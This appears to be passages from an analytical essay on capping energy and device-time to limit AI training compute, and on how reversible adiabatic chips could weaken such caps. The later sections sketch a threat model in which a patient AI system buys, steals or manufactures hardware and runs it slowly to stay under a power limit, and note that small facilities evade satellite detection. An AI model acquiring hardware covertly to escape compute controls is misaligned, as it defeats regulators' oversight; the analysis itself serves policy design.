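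Current prices also give owners a reason to run reversible chips faster. For a given job, a slower machine needs more hardware but less electricity. Under the af law, the total bill is smallest when the two cost the same. An H100's price is about ten times what its electricity costs over five years. If a reversible chip had the same balance of costs, its owner would save money by running it about three times faster. Without a cap, owners would have a reason to run reversible chips slowly only once hardware became much cheaper relative to electricity.

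Uncomputing increases the device-time that reversible computing needs, but an energy cap still sets no firm limit on computation, because a sufficiently large and slow machine can provide the extra device-time. If the reversible version of a job takes g times as many operations, it needs g² times the device-time to use the same energy. For a job of 1,024 segments, Bennett's scheme needs about 15 times the device-time with 63 stored checkpoints, and more than 3,000 times with 11.

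Erasing the data a machine has to clear at the end also requires little energy. Suppose a training run reads 10¹⁴ bits of text and produces 10¹³ bits of model weights. Erasing both would take at least 3 × 10⁻⁷ joules, even if the run took 10²⁶ operations. Correcting errors would add more, in proportion to the number of errors.

If the number of devices is fixed, an energy cap does limit how much a system can compute by a deadline. Performing W operations on N devices in time t takes energy aW²/(Nt), where a is a constant, so finishing in 100 days takes a hundred times as much energy as finishing in 10,000 days, or 27 years. A company competing to release a model cannot wait that long, so an energy cap limits it more than it limits a developer with the same machines and no deadline.

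### Capping energy and device-time together

A regulator could also cap the devices. If D is the largest device-time the rules allow, a machine that follows the af law can perform at most

W = √(ED/a)

operations with energy E. Cutting both allowances tenfold cuts the work tenfold. Evading one of them brings less than it would with conventional chips, because a system that secretly obtained 100 times its energy allowance could do only ten times as much work.

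The same formula repairs Schneier's argument. Suppose a reversible machine built from the example circuit could use all the energy the Sun emits in one year, spread over the present age of the universe. To step through 2²⁵⁶ keys at one cycle per key, it would need about 10⁸⁰ devices, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. Leakage would make the task harder.

Like any cap based on efficiency, a joint cap would need revision as technology improved. The constant a depends on the circuit's resistance, capacitance and voltage, and reducing it to a quarter doubles the work possible under the same two allowances.

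A cap on device-time can also work alone, because every device has a top speed. For example, Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s. Together, these chips perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. That would still be true if they used a tenth of the electricity. A limit based on speed also deals correctly with slow reversible chips, which count for less because they compute less. However, inspectors would have to know what hardware exists. An energy cap can help with that, since unexplained electricity use may lead them to undeclared machines.

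### Why an energy cap would work on today's machines

Running the chips that train AI today more slowly saves little energy, because leakage and unreliable transistors limit how far their owners can lower the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimate that all future improvements to CMOS together might raise 16-bit efficiency about 200-fold over the H100. A regulator could allow for that entire improvement when setting an energy cap and still meaningfully limit how much an AI system can compute.

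Adiabatic computing is far from ready. The best measured result from an adiabatic chip with its own power supply is Vaire's energy saving of about 30% on an adder. Even if the technology worked perfectly, a developer who wanted ten times the computing from a fixed amount of power would need a hundred times as many devices, and at current prices the devices cost much more than the energy.

Large power supplies are also hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one automated test on satellite images identified every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts. A site that size usually needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for the building. It also needs transformers and either a grid connection or a private power plant, all of which leave records.

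### A patient system that can acquire hardware

Small facilities can escape detection even when they use conventional chips. The same satellite test missed all four of the data centres below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 100 of them draw about 100 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary businesses, and fit in a shipping container. At peak speed, those 100 chips could complete 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in about four months. A facility at the 10-megawatt threshold could complete 10²⁶ in the same time.

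An energy cap allows more computing as chips become more efficient. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a facility with the computing speed of 10,000 H100s will draw only one megawatt after about seven years. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms reduce the computing that a dangerous capability requires, so a threshold that is safe today may later be too high. Monitoring energy use would not reveal these improvements in algorithms.

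Reversible hardware would weaken the cap in a different way, by letting a system trade time and devices for energy. An AI system that pursued a goal over decades might accept a delay that no company would. If it could also buy, steal or manufacture hardware, it could add devices and run all of them more slowly without exceeding its power limit. Doubling its devices every year would raise its total computing speed by 41% a year on constant power, about as fast as the efficiency of AI chips improves now.

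Leakage would eventually stop this growth, but a machine under a tight power cap could still reach that point. The number of devices a machine needs to reach its most efficient speed is proportional to its power. The example circuit needs 5 × 10²⁰ devices at one gigawatt but only 5 × 10¹⁵ at ten kilowatts, about the number of transistors in 62,500 H100s. Frank and Edwards's model also shows the advantage of adiabatic chips growing as the available power shrinks. A regulator who cut a suspicious system's power would therefore push it towards the conditions that best suit reversible hardware.

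The danger depends on how cheaply someone can make adiabatic devices with low leakage, and on whether the AI system can get them unnoticed. Neither depends on the Landauer bound. If such devices became cheap, a regulator would have to count them as well as the energy used. They could be harder to find than a power station, because each would draw only a few trillionths of a watt at its best speed.
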